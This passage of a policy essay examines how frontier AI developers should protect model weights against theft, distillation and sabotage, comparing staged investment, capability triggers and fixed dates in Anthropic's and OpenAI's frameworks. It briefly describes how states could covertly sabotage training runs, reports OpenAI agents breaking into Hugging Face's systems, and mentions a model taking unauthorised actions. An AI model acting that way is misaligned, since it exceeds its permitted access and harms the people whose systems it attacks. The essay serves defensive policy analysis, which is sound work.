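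Hendrycks and his co-authors don't think a large lead would necessarily be safe. They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's project if it feared the rival was about to gain overwhelming power. Whether a lead is worth protecting therefore depends partly on what the leader plans to do with it. A developer that would use the extra months to test its models has a better case for protecting its lead than one that would use them to race ahead.

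### Protection for a developer with no lead

A company that had lost its lead, or published all its weights, could still lose its ability to develop new models. Thiergart argues this for the case where China has caught up. Once AI does much of the work of AI research, each side has a strong incentive to disrupt the other. She thinks a delay of days, weeks or months then might leave the victim permanently behind. Other countries with skilled hackers might want to attack too.

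Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a state might sabotage a rival's AI project. Insiders could tamper with training data or weights, and hackers could quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Training results are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so the victim might mistake an attack for bad luck. Attackers could also act more openly by disabling a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant. As a last resort, a state could fire missiles at the data centre itself.

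Hendrycks and his co-authors start from this threat but reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Thiergart's. They think that each side's ability to sabotage the other could deter both from reckless attempts at dominance, much as nuclear weapons deter a first strike. They call trying to harden massive data centres "extraordinarily prohibitive and unwise", and want states to agree not to do it. Burying a data centre to protect it from missiles could make construction take three to five times as long, and attackers could sabotage the site before it opened.

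*Superintelligence Strategy* calls for developers to protect weights from terrorists and small hostile states. That probably means SL3 or SL4 on RAND's scale, so the paper supports considerably better security, but not SL5.

Their plan is weaker if only one side stays vulnerable. In AI 2027, China isolates its computers early and American retaliation mostly fails. An American developer that left itself open to sabotage for the sake of stability would need some assurance that China was equally exposed. Hardening against hackers might also make a rival more tempted to use missiles, but avoiding that risk doesn't seem to justify leaving a training run easy to corrupt.

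Protection against sabotage overlaps only partly with protection against theft. Limiting outgoing data doesn't stop someone from corrupting incoming data. A developer also needs to check training data, require two people to approve important changes, keep clean backups and arrange spare power and cooling. Staff vetting and isolated networks help with both.

### Which spending should come first

The right priority depends on what a developer has that its rivals don't.

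| Developer's situation | Loss to prevent first | Spending this favours |
|---|---|---|
| Has an unreleased model well ahead of its rivals' | Theft of the whole model | Hardening the weights |
| Sells its best model to the public | Distillation | Account checks and sharing warnings with other developers |
| Relies on secret methods, and its rivals have plenty of chips | Leaks of know-how | Compartments and insider threat programmes |
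| Has no lead, or publishes its weights | Sabotage | Checks on data and code, backups, physical protection |

Spending to prevent distillation has limited prospects of success. According to *DistillGuard* (2026), a developer can't tell a single distillation query from a legitimate one. Patterns across many accounts are easier to spot, and the agencies recommend looking for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and sharing information between companies. They also suggest subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, which could harm wrongly suspected customers. Defences are still at an early stage, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), and Lambert thinks stopping distillation completely is almost impossible. But these measures mostly require software and staff, so they needn't delay the long construction of shielded buildings.

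For a leading American developer in late 2026, the evidence favours protecting the weights of unreleased models first, especially models that speed up AI research. The case for an expensive programme to protect models already on sale is much weaker, because a rival can copy many of their abilities within months without stealing the weights. Insider threat programmes deserve early funding in either case, since a disloyal employee could leak know-how, steal weights or sabotage a training run.

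## The case for staged investment

A developer that chooses to protect its unreleased models first must still decide how much protection to buy now. Under staged investment, it would raise security step by step as models, threats and knowledge develop, rather than aim for SL5 from the start.

Few people argue directly for delaying protection against nation states. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) comes closest to a public defence of delay. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of AI companies' safety policies in 2023 and led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's, but the post gives only his own views. He writes that when Anthropic tried to prepare for attacks by state-backed programmes, it could either take long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort or "simply work to improve security incrementally". He prefers targets that are ambitious but achievable, and suggests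 that a runner will finish a race faster by trying for a personal record than for a world record.

Some writers support parts of the case without arguing for delay. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American security regimes, in industries from nuclear power to card payments, and recommends proportionality, which means matching requirements to each organisation's risk and its capacity to meet them.

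| Argument for staging | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A company should make one security level work before paying for the next | RAND, with an exception for slow measures |
| A company shouldn't pay for state-level security alone | Karnofsky and Anthropic |
| Protecting weights can crowd out ordinary security | Karnofsky |
| Overly strict rules can slow innovation | Mitch and colleagues, as a risk to weigh |
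| Early designs may become obsolete | A reconstruction, based on open questions in the draft SL5 standard |
| Later work may be cheaper and better | A reconstruction, based on how far security research has moved since 2024 |

### What hardening costs

The most specific public figure for the cost of SL5 is Ladish's guess, in February 2024, that it might take about a third of an AI company's total budget. He added that his estimate wasn't "super-calibrated". It is also unclear how the share would change as companies grow. A shielded wall costs about the same whether the chips behind it cost $1 billion or $10 billion, so a company that has since multiplied its spending on chips might need much less than a third. But if his guess covers only spending, it leaves out lost research time.

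Nevo's "tens of billions" is the price of complete government-owned data centres. Any data centre needs land, power and equipment, so this figure doesn't show how much security adds to the price.

No better public cost estimate seems to exist. In early 2025, Lahav and Nevo listed the cost of reaching SL3, SL4 and SL5 among the subjects that most needed research. They had done some preliminary analysis but said the trade-off with productivity still needed robust work. Mitch and colleagues give only qualitative ratings of the burden on industry. They expect government-enforced standards to give the best protection against states and to impose the largest burden.

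Lost productivity is probably the hardest drawback to estimate. According to RAND, SL4 requires significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than the levels below it. At SL5, staff couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about measures like these, which affect how people work together.

Responding to alarms costs money too. FAI notes that a data centre operator has to weigh containing an attack against losing computing time. If a cluster costs $10 billion a year, stopping it for a day over a false alarm wastes about $27 million. FAI also warns that monitoring tools from ordinary corporate networks may not cope with the amount of data moving through an AI data centre.

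Strict vetting could make a company lose some of its best people. Thiergart says that a very high proportion of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens, and that the labs may be unable to replace some of them. Her only figure is an informal impression that perhaps 70% of xAI's technical staff are East Asian. This is weak evidence of how many would fail a security check, because it describes their origins rather than their citizenship. She argues more convincingly that China has a larger pool of talent, so the United States can't easily do without foreign researchers who want to work there. She also doubts that labs could persuade their engineers to move to remote secure sites.

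Kannegieter warns that excluding foreign researchers might also stifle the collaboration needed to solve hard problems in AI, including safety. Mitch and colleagues add that strict requirements could reduce competition because large companies can absorb them more easily than small ones.

Some of these costs may fall as AI improves. Thiergart and colleagues expect a frontier model's value to come more from research inside the company and less from selling access to customers. Cutting its best model off from the internet would then cost a company less revenue.

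### Why a company that pays alone falls behind

Suppose two equally good companies each spend $30 billion a year, and their progress is proportional to what they spend on research. If one diverts a third of its budget to security, it makes eight months' progress in a year and finishes four months behind the other. If both divert a third, they stay level with each other but lose ground to any foreign rival that doesn't.

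Ladish calls this a "tragedy of the commons". He thinks commercial incentives might be enough to get companies to SL3, and perhaps some of them to SL4, but not to SL5. Part of the reason is that a company doesn't bear all the harm. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that hides a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war. The backdoor wouldn't affect the company's profits in peacetime.

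Hardening may also protect the country less if only one company does it. Suppose a state has a 50% chance of stealing each of two companies' models, hardening cuts this to 5%, and the two attempts are independent. If neither company hardens, the state has a 75% chance of getting at least one model. If only one hardens, the chance is about 53%, and if both do, it falls to about 10%. The second company's spending therefore reduces the risk nearly twice as much as the first's. This argument is weaker for a company far ahead of its rivals, because a thief can't get an equally good model elsewhere.

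GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised under its old policy to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. The company had introduced its ASL-3 protections alone and at a reasonable cost, but thought stronger ones might be impossible without collective action. Partly for that reason, it dropped the promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still keeps recommendations for the whole industry in a separate section.

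According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would be capable enough for the old promise to require protection against state-backed theft. He saw no plausible way to provide it that quickly except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He expects that some competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity. He also thinks outsiders would see it as crying wolf, because there isn't yet convincing evidence that the risk is high.

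This is a good argument against one company stopping development until it reaches SL5, but a weaker one against starting the slow parts of the work while development continues. If protection can't be ready within two years, there is also reason to begin now, unless it will almost certainly be needed before it could be ready. Anthropic's plans include "moonshot R&D" on unprecedented levels of security, so even its staged approach involves some early work on the hardest problems.

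Ladish sees the same competitive problem but wants the government to help solve it, so that companies don't have to choose between paying for security alone and waiting. If he is right that a shared requirement would remove much of the disadvantage, the problem is mainly about who pays and is a poor reason for everyone to delay. The requirement would not cover foreign rivals, however.

### Designs that may not last

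A developer that builds now could build the wrong thing. Under the draft SL5 standard, the building rules a developer needs depend on whether it wants to prevent only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research methods. Thiergart and colleagues add that SL5 may call for an updated version of the rules, with additions written for AI data centres. The US government's advice, in Guo and Tomlinson's July draft, is not settled either.

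Security knowledge has also improved quickly. In 2024, RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and warned that it expected recommendations on AI-specific defences to change rapidly. Two years later, it proposed an inference facility that builders could start on immediately. A developer that committed to a complete design in 2024 would have missed two years of this work.

But that knowledge came from people working on the problem. If every developer waits for someone else to produce a better design, progress will be slower. Developers can also learn some things only by building, such as how much a shielded room slows down the researchers who use it.

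Waiting can also rule out some protections, because developers can't add them to chips and buildings later. The risk of obsolescence is therefore a good reason to delay the most expensive construction, but not research, small prototypes or negotiations with suppliers.

### Getting the basics right first

RAND's advice on the order of investment reflects how steeply costs rise from one security level to the next. Spending on one kind of defence also doesn't make up for a gap in another. Better shielding at LastPass's data centres wouldn't have helped prevent the password manager's breach, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

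To see why the order matters, suppose a thief can try two independent routes to the weights. A contractor's account gives a 50% chance of success, and eavesdropping on the hardware's emissions gives 10%. The chance that at least one works is 55%.

| Defences | Contractor's account | Eavesdropping | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 55% |
| Shielding only | 50% | 1% | 50.5% |
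| Better account controls only | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Both | 10% | 1% | 11% |

Account controls alone reduce the risk by 36 percentage points, while shielding alone reduces it by less than five. Once account controls are in place, shielding reduces it by about another eight points. Advanced measures therefore add some protection before the basics work, but they add more afterwards.

Karnofsky worries that Anthropic got this balance wrong. To meet its ASL-3 standard, the company concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on outgoing data. He still considers those limits a fairly good bet, but fears that the company neglected the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against many threats. He once emphasised protecting weights himself, but now thinks it may not be the best priority. His position gives him a close view of the company's choices, but he does not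 estimate how much the neglect weakened security.

RAND's exception for slow measures can fit this advice because different people can often do the two kinds of work. An architect designing a shielded building, for example, has little to do with the staff who manage contractors' accounts. But both kinds of work need security specialists who know how state hackers operate, and a company with very few of them may have to choose between the two.

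An intruder already inside may also keep access after later upgrades, for example through the compromised hardware that Harris and Harris fear could be deep within American data centres.

### When a two-year delay pays

In the earlier invented example, a two-year delay raises the risk of finishing late from 45% to 70% on the faster forecast, and from 15% to 30% on the slower one. Developers can compare this added risk with the savings from waiting.

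Suppose the two-year delay saves $5 billion. That is plausible for a large programme, since putting off $50 billion of spending for two years saves about $4.6 billion if money earns 5% a year. On the faster forecast, waiting is then worthwhile only if H, the average harm from finishing late, is less than $20 billion ($5 billion ÷ 0.25). On the slower forecast, H must be less than about $33 billion ($5 billion ÷ 0.15).

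H is the harm from a theft that the defences would have stopped, multiplied by the probability that finishing late leads to such a theft. That probability is less than one because a state might not attempt a theft, might fail even without the defences, or might succeed despite SL5. The less likely a preventable theft is, the more harm it would have to cause to justify an early start.

| Chance that finishing late leads to a preventable theft | Waiting pays on the faster forecast if the theft costs less than | Waiting pays on the slower forecast if the theft costs less than |
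|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20 billion | $33 billion |
| 50% | $40 billion | $67 billion |
| 20% | $100 billion | $167 billion |
| 5% | $400 billion | $667 billion |

Changing the forecast raises the limit by only two thirds, while lowering the chance of a preventable theft from 100% to 5% multiplies it by 20. The two forecasters' disagreement about AI progress affects the decision only if H is between $20 billion and $33 billion. Below that range both should wait, and above it both should start now.

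Forecasts can differ by more than these two do, and someone certain that stronger security won't be needed until much later could wait without adding any risk. But for people who see a substantial chance that it will be needed in the next several years, estimates of harm probably matter more than the choice of forecast. Someone who thinks a theft would cost a developer little more than a $5 billion training run should wait under either forecast. Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that a theft could end the United States' lead in AI would presumably put the harm far above $33 billion, and might start now even if a preventable theft were fairly unlikely.

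The limits also depend on how much waiting saves. If a company with a $30 billion annual budget could avoid two years of Ladish's one-third cost, it would save $20 billion, and the limits in the first row would rise to $80 billion and $133 billion. A 25% chance that a site designed today would turn out to be useless would reduce the benefit of starting now by a quarter. With the original $5 billion saving, the limits would then be about $27 billion and $44 billion, before counting the money wasted on the site.

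A company and a government could also agree on every number in the example and still disagree about when to begin, because they count different losses. Under the faster forecast, a company that expects to bear a tenth of the harm would prefer to wait unless a preventable theft that was otherwise certain would cost the whole country more than $200 billion. For a government that paid the same cost and bore all of the harm, the threshold would be $20 billion.

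Someone who favours staging may therefore expect fast AI progress but doubt that SL5 would stop a determined state, or think it would slow research too much. Someone who wants to start now may expect slower progress but fear a theft more. Better forecasts of AI progress wouldn't settle this disagreement. A prototype would give better evidence of how much SL5 would slow research, and skilled attackers could test whether its defences work. The harm from a theft is harder to estimate in advance because, as Mitch and colleagues point out, there is little precedent for a security failure at an AI company seriously harming society.

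## Capability triggers and fixed dates

A developer that raises its security in stages needs a rule for when the next stage begins. With a capability trigger, it begins when a model can do certain things, and with calendar-driven hardening, it begins on a set date. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published safety frameworks built on triggers, but since February 2026 Anthropic has relied more on dated goals.

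### How each rule works

A capability trigger has five steps:

1. The developer names an ability that would make a model dangerous in the wrong hands, such as helping a beginner to make a biological weapon.
2. It tests its models for that ability.
3. It compares the results with a threshold.
4. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to meet a stronger security standard.
5. It holds back training or release until it meets the standard.

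Holding back only a model's release does little to prevent theft, because a thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) accounts for this by requiring security controls during development, as well as safeguards before release, when a model reaches a "High" threshold. At a "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model.

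A calendar rule sets a date for reaching a security level and needs no capability tests. A developer might decide to reach SL4 by January 2028, whatever its models can do by then. The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 is such a rule. Builders and chip suppliers can plan around a date, and it is easy to see whether a developer has missed it.

But choosing a date means relying on a forecast, so the developer may pay for protection long before it needs it. In the earlier invented example, a four-year project may finish too late, but in 30% of cases under the faster forecast and 70% under the slower one, it finishes more than two years early.

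### Nine months' warning

Suppose a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold nine months before the need date. A six-month upgrade started at once would finish three months early, but a three-year upgrade would finish 27 months late. In the second case, the developer would have to either work with a model it can't protect or stop for 27 months.

If the trigger always comes nine months before the need date, the three-year upgrade will be 27 months late whether that date is in 2028 or 2040. Slower progress helps only if it also lengthens the warning. At a quarter of the speed, for example, the nine months would become three years, just enough time to finish the upgrade.

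The gap between tests also uses up some of the warning. A developer that tests every six months may discover an ability up to six months after a model acquires it. The developer then has between three and nine months left, so a six-month upgrade will be late about half the time. If it tested every three months, it would always have at least six months left.

In October 2024, Anthropic instead lengthened its testing interval from three months to six. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. The longer interval is reasonable if hasty tests miss dangerous abilities, but it leaves less time to respond to what the tests find.

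### Anthropic's triggers from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates the company's September 2023 promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. The policy grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

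The first version included a safety margin. Anthropic's tests were supposed to identify a model while it would still need six times as much effective computing power to reach the threshold. If effective computing power grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation, that margin gives about eight months' warning, or four if progress doubles in speed.

| Warning wanted | Margin needed at 15-fold growth a year |
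|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 times |
| 9 months | 8 times |
| 1 year | 15 times |
| 3 years | 3,375 times |

To get three years' warning, a developer would have to recognise the danger in a model with less than a three-thousandth of the dangerous model's effective computing power. Even the sixfold margin proved too ambitious. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to provide that margin, and that its methods couldn't predict margins with confidence. It dropped the fixed figure that October.

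The same revision removed the trigger that automatically required stronger security for a model able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't justify ASL-3, and made it a reason for further testing instead. In March 2025 it also dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before it had models at the current one. Anthropic had a reason for each change, but the second made it more likely that it would have a model before anyone had agreed how to judge it.

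Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 over the risk of biological weapons. It had published a list of planned ASL-3 security measures seven months earlier, when many were already in place. The measures included requiring several people to approve access to the weights, allowing only approved software on staff computers, and planting fake weights to catch intruders. Anthropic therefore spent at least seven months preparing to meet a standard that didn't cover the attackers who are hardest to stop.

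Greenblatt had criticised Anthropic for its late decision to exclude sophisticated insiders from the standard. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from many people getting unrestricted access to a model, and that a trick for bypassing its safeguards was more likely to give them that access than theft was. It added that few employees could steal the model. This reasoning makes sense for weapons made by beginners, but not for a state that wants a model for AI research, because a state needs only one copy and might recruit one of those few employees.

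### When the tests don't give an answer

Anthropic expected its thresholds to produce clear moments at which it could show governments that AI had become dangerous, but found them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

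Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. If it had waited for proof, it would have had weaker protection for all of that time. Acting when it couldn't rule out the danger was the better policy for protecting the model, but it gave the company a weak case for asking others to do the same.

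Anthropic could take that precaution for ASL-3, but the next thresholds were more difficult. Karnofsky thought if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one, it would have to pause or slow its work, with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the defences were on track, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements.

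His account suggests that a long lead time can make the tests less reliable as well as delay the defences. In the example above, a company that admits its model has crossed the threshold loses no time if the upgrade takes six months, but loses 27 months if it takes three years. A company facing the longer upgrade has a strong reason to read an ambiguous test as showing that its model is below the threshold, and its own staff usually interpret the results.

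On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, but said that it was increasingly hard to be confident and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It replaced the policy two weeks later.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: the ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that a company would struggle to meet alone. To illustrate the last, it cited RAND's 2024 view that SL5 was not yet possible.

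RAND's view explains why a company couldn't promise SL5 by itself, but it doesn't support the broader conclusion Anthropic drew from it. The strongest protection that Anthropic now recommends to the industry is roughly SL4, which RAND did not call impossible. Anthropic must therefore justify its unwillingness to promise SL4 with its other arguments, mainly the disadvantage of slowing down while competitors continue.

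Version 3.4, in force since July, sets out the thresholds in a table, with Anthropic's own plans next to its recommendations for all developers. These are the parts that concern security:

| What a model can do | Recommended for the whole industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Maintain or improve ASL-3 |
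| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Probably about SL4, depending on the likely attackers | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
| Replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers | Probably about SL4, with no significant extra risk even from top-tier states | Ambitious security research, and central records that AI searches for threats |

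The last row lists the state attackers that advocates of immediate hardening worry about most. Those states would probably make it a top priority to steal a model that could replace a company's researchers, and defending against that requires SL5. SL4 therefore seems too low for the goal in the same row, unless Anthropic expects an agreement to bind the strongest states. Anthropic does say that countries in a credible safety regime needn't treat one another as threats to their weights.

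Anthropic no longer has to meet a particular security level when a model reaches the last row. It must publish a report on the risks, and an outside expert must review the report if the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic has also promised to delay development if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The same promise applies if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protection is worse than theirs.

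The first promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival that stole the model could release Anthropic from its duty to delay. The promise is still valuable before a theft, because a developer with a clear lead has the most to lose and is in the best position to slow down.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument but decides for itself what counts as one. He sees almost no meaningful commitments left on model releases. GovAI is more favourable, and thinks it is better to admit constraints than to retain promises a company won't fulfil. But it worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Both points seem right. Under the old policy, Anthropic also decided whether it had met the standard, but it had at least promised to stop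 if it hadn't.

### A threshold that keeps moving

Anthropic has also revised the research threshold twice since February. The first version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the overall pace of progress, which is much harder.

In July, Anthropic decided that AI would not cross the threshold if it made research much faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress stayed at its old speed because ideas were becoming harder to find. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress gives less reason to expect that. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

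The July definition is a poor guide to when the weights need protection. A model that doubles the speed of research is valuable to a thief even if the developer's progress has been slowing for other reasons. The thief is behind, so it might still have many easy improvements to make. A security trigger should therefore be based on how much a model would help a rival rather than on how fast its developer is progressing.

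### Anthropic's dated goals

The rewrite added a public roadmap with target dates. Anthropic says the dates are not hard commitments, but that it will report its progress openly and try not to weaken a goal just because it missed it. The main security goal, due on 1 July 2027, is to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements to Anthropic's internal systems.

Yet Anthropic thinks its AI could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". If so, the model could exist up to six months before the main effort to protect it is finished. Anthropic expects to have met most of its other goals by then, and some security improvements will presumably be ready before July. But a fixed date doesn't guarantee that protection arrives in time, even when the company setting it expects fast progress.

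Anthropic has also delayed one of the roadmap's goals. Its *Previous goals*, an archive of old targets, shows that the company planned to finish the first phase of a study of extreme security by 15 May 2026. This phase would list the components needed for isolated networks and strict physical controls, and estimate their costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September so that staff could work on the broader improvements. The company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

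In October the company reported that it had broadly achieved the study's substantive goals. It had built prototypes to measure lost productivity and listed the controls it would need, but had not focused on the corresponding physical security. It also planned to run inference systems in isolated environments in the near future. A four-and-a-half-month delay is modest for such work, and moving staff to basic security may well have reduced the risk more. But the decision shows how a company under pressure tends to postpone the slowest work first, because that work helps least in the next few months.

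Anthropic met another goal in October, almost three months early. It built an automated system that finds ways around its biological weapons safeguards better than the outside researchers it pays to look for them. Fixed dates appear to work better for a well-defined software project than for a redesign of the company's infrastructure, although a handful of goals is too few to be sure.

### OpenAI's trigger in August 2026

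OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The table lists its thresholds beside those of its two rivals.

| Developer | Ability | Security response | Attackers named beside the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Helps beginners make known biological or chemical threats, automates serious cyberattacks, or is as useful as a research engineer assisting every researcher | OpenAI's "High" security controls | None |
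| OpenAI, Critical | Creates highly dangerous new biological threats, attacks hardened systems unaided, or fully automates AI research | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | None |
| Anthropic | Replaces or dramatically speeds up research teams | About SL4, as a recommendation to the industry | Top-tier states |
| Google DeepMind, as of 2025 | Varies | Generally aligned with SL2, SL3 or SL4, as a recommendation | States, through RAND's definition of SL4 |

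The same model could set off one company's trigger and not another's. One of OpenAI's tests for fully automated AI research is whether, for several months, a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic would roughly meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's.

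OpenAI's rule is the strictest as written, because it calls for a halt. OpenAI first had to apply it in August, when a few days of testing led it to conclude that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. The company announced this the next day, 7 August, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It introduced stricter controls, including stronger protection and encryption for the weights, and paused work on Astra that didn't meet them.

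OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved in that incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold and that the new requirements had caused great cost and delay. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and released the model two days later.

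The trigger changed what OpenAI did, which is evidence that such rules aren't only for show. But OpenAI stopped only the development activities that fell short of its new requirements. It released the model less than four weeks after the first warning, which is enough time to isolate test systems or add monitoring but not to build a shielded data centre or order new chips.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also concentrates on threats other than theft by a state. It identifies two ways in which such a model could cause severe cyber harm: malicious people could use it, or the model could take unauthorised actions itself. A thief, however, could run the model without OpenAI's monitoring. Three months later, anonymous insiders still placed the company at or just below SL3, which is two levels below the top of RAND's scale, although Astra had reached the highest threshold in OpenAI's own framework.

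*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because it doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The August episode partly supports this objection. OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but outsiders have no agreed number or attacker to check that judgement against. OpenAI plans to revise the framework.

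Nevo argued in 2025 that companies left to themselves would spend too little on security. Current policies largely support his argument. Anthropic now says it can't commit to its own industry recommendations unless others act too. OpenAI has shown that it will accept some delay on its own, but for weeks rather than years. None of the three frameworks commits its company to SL5 at any threshold.

### Earlier thresholds and wider margins

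A developer can get more warning by choosing a less advanced capability as the trigger. This is partly why OpenAI has a High threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI says that by the time a model reaches that threshold, it needs to have made significant progress on the large security investments that the Critical threshold will require. Anthropic likewise suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds to its policy.

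An earlier trigger might extend nine months' warning to 18, but probably not to three years. To give three years' warning of the hacking ability that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026, a test would have had to detect signs of it in September 2023. Anthropic describes the language models of that time as essentially chat interfaces. If the threshold had been low enough for them to meet, every leading model would probably have met it, and the trigger would have worked much like a fixed start date.

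Developers could more easily adopt a wider margin for doubt. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools or prompting may reveal more. These habits reduce the chance of acting too late but cause more false alarms. A false alarm does little harm if the developer responds by encrypting another set of files, but a great deal if it stops training for two years.

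### Dates for slow work and triggers for quick work

The most promising fix is to use fixed dates for slow work and capability triggers for quick work. Suppose again that a trigger gives nine months' warning, and that full protection has a slow part that takes three years and a quick part that takes six months. The developer doesn't know when it will need the protection. It can start both parts when the trigger fires, finish both by a fixed date three years from now, or start the slow part now and the quick part when the trigger fires.

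| Need date | Trigger for everything | Fixed date for everything | Date for the slow part, trigger for the quick part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years from now | 27 months late | 12 months late | Slow part 12 months late, quick part 3 months early |
| 4 years from now | 27 months late | 12 months early | Slow part 12 months early, quick part 3 months early |
| 10 years from now | 27 months late | 7 years early | Slow part 7 years early, quick part 3 months early |

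With the two rules combined, protection never arrives later than it would under either rule alone. If protection is needed early, the developer at least has the quick measures in place. If it is needed late, the developer has paid for the slow measures too soon but hasn't spent years working under the most disruptive restrictions.

The benefit of waiting for a trigger depends on how much of a burden the quick measures are while they run. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Cutting off remote work or outside access would also be a daily burden, so a developer has good reason to wait for a trigger before doing it.

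The slow part still needs a date, and choosing one depends on the same forecasts and costs that people disagree about. The developer can limit the damage from a bad choice by setting dates for separate steps, such as finishing a design or signing a chip contract, and reviewing the later ones as evidence arrives. If a model crosses an early threshold, the developer can bring the remaining dates forward. It should be more reluctant to move them back, because a company under competitive pressure can usually find a reason to delay.

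## Preparing the option to harden quickly

A middle position between hardening now and waiting, usually called optionality, is to finish the slow groundwork early and decide later whether to switch on full protection. It appeals to people with very different timelines because nobody has to work under SL5 restrictions until there is a reason to.

Nevo built his 2025 proposal for a national sprint around this idea. He wants the United States to develop tools that could quickly raise security "up to and including SL5", even if nobody uses all of them immediately. He argues that having the option does not by itself slow AI progress.

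This is largely right about the restrictions, which cause most of the lost productivity and would not yet be in force. But preparation also takes skilled people. Anthropic's postponed study of extreme security shows that even research on paper can compete with more urgent work. Government engineers could do some of the preparation, though most of the people who know how the labs' systems work are at the labs.

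### The five areas of Nevo's sprint

| Area | What the government would do |
|---|---|
| Software | Help companies audit their code, and have DARPA, the US military's research agency, develop ways to rewrite insecure software and prove that it meets its specification |
| Hardware | Share its technology for resisting tampering and blocking emissions, fund more secure chips and clusters, and map the supply chain |
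| People | Help companies screen staff with sensitive access, and protect staff from threats |
| Facilities | Study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, build small pilots, then build full-scale sites |
| Security operations | Attack important AI systems every three months as a foreign state would, and share intelligence about threats |

Most of the money in this two-to-three-year programme, tens of billions of dollars, would go on the full-scale sites. The government would own them and run them in partnership with industry, much as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo thinks each measure is worth taking on its own, so agencies could begin some before anyone approved the whole programme.

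Parts of the plan would require the government to change its practices or the law. Nevo acknowledges that officials have kept some anti-tamper technology from companies because it is sensitive. Better screening might require exceptions to employment law, and he cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent.

He also suggests a reserve of critical AI components, similar to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. The comparison is weak for AI chips because, unlike oil, they lose most of their usefulness after ten years in storage. A reserve makes more sense for parts that change slowly, such as electrical equipment.

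### Who should pay

Nevo argues for public money because he thinks companies underspend on security, since much of the harm falls on others and a company that pays alone loses ground to its rivals. In 2025 he cited the companies' published plans as evidence. Google DeepMind, for example, planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties.

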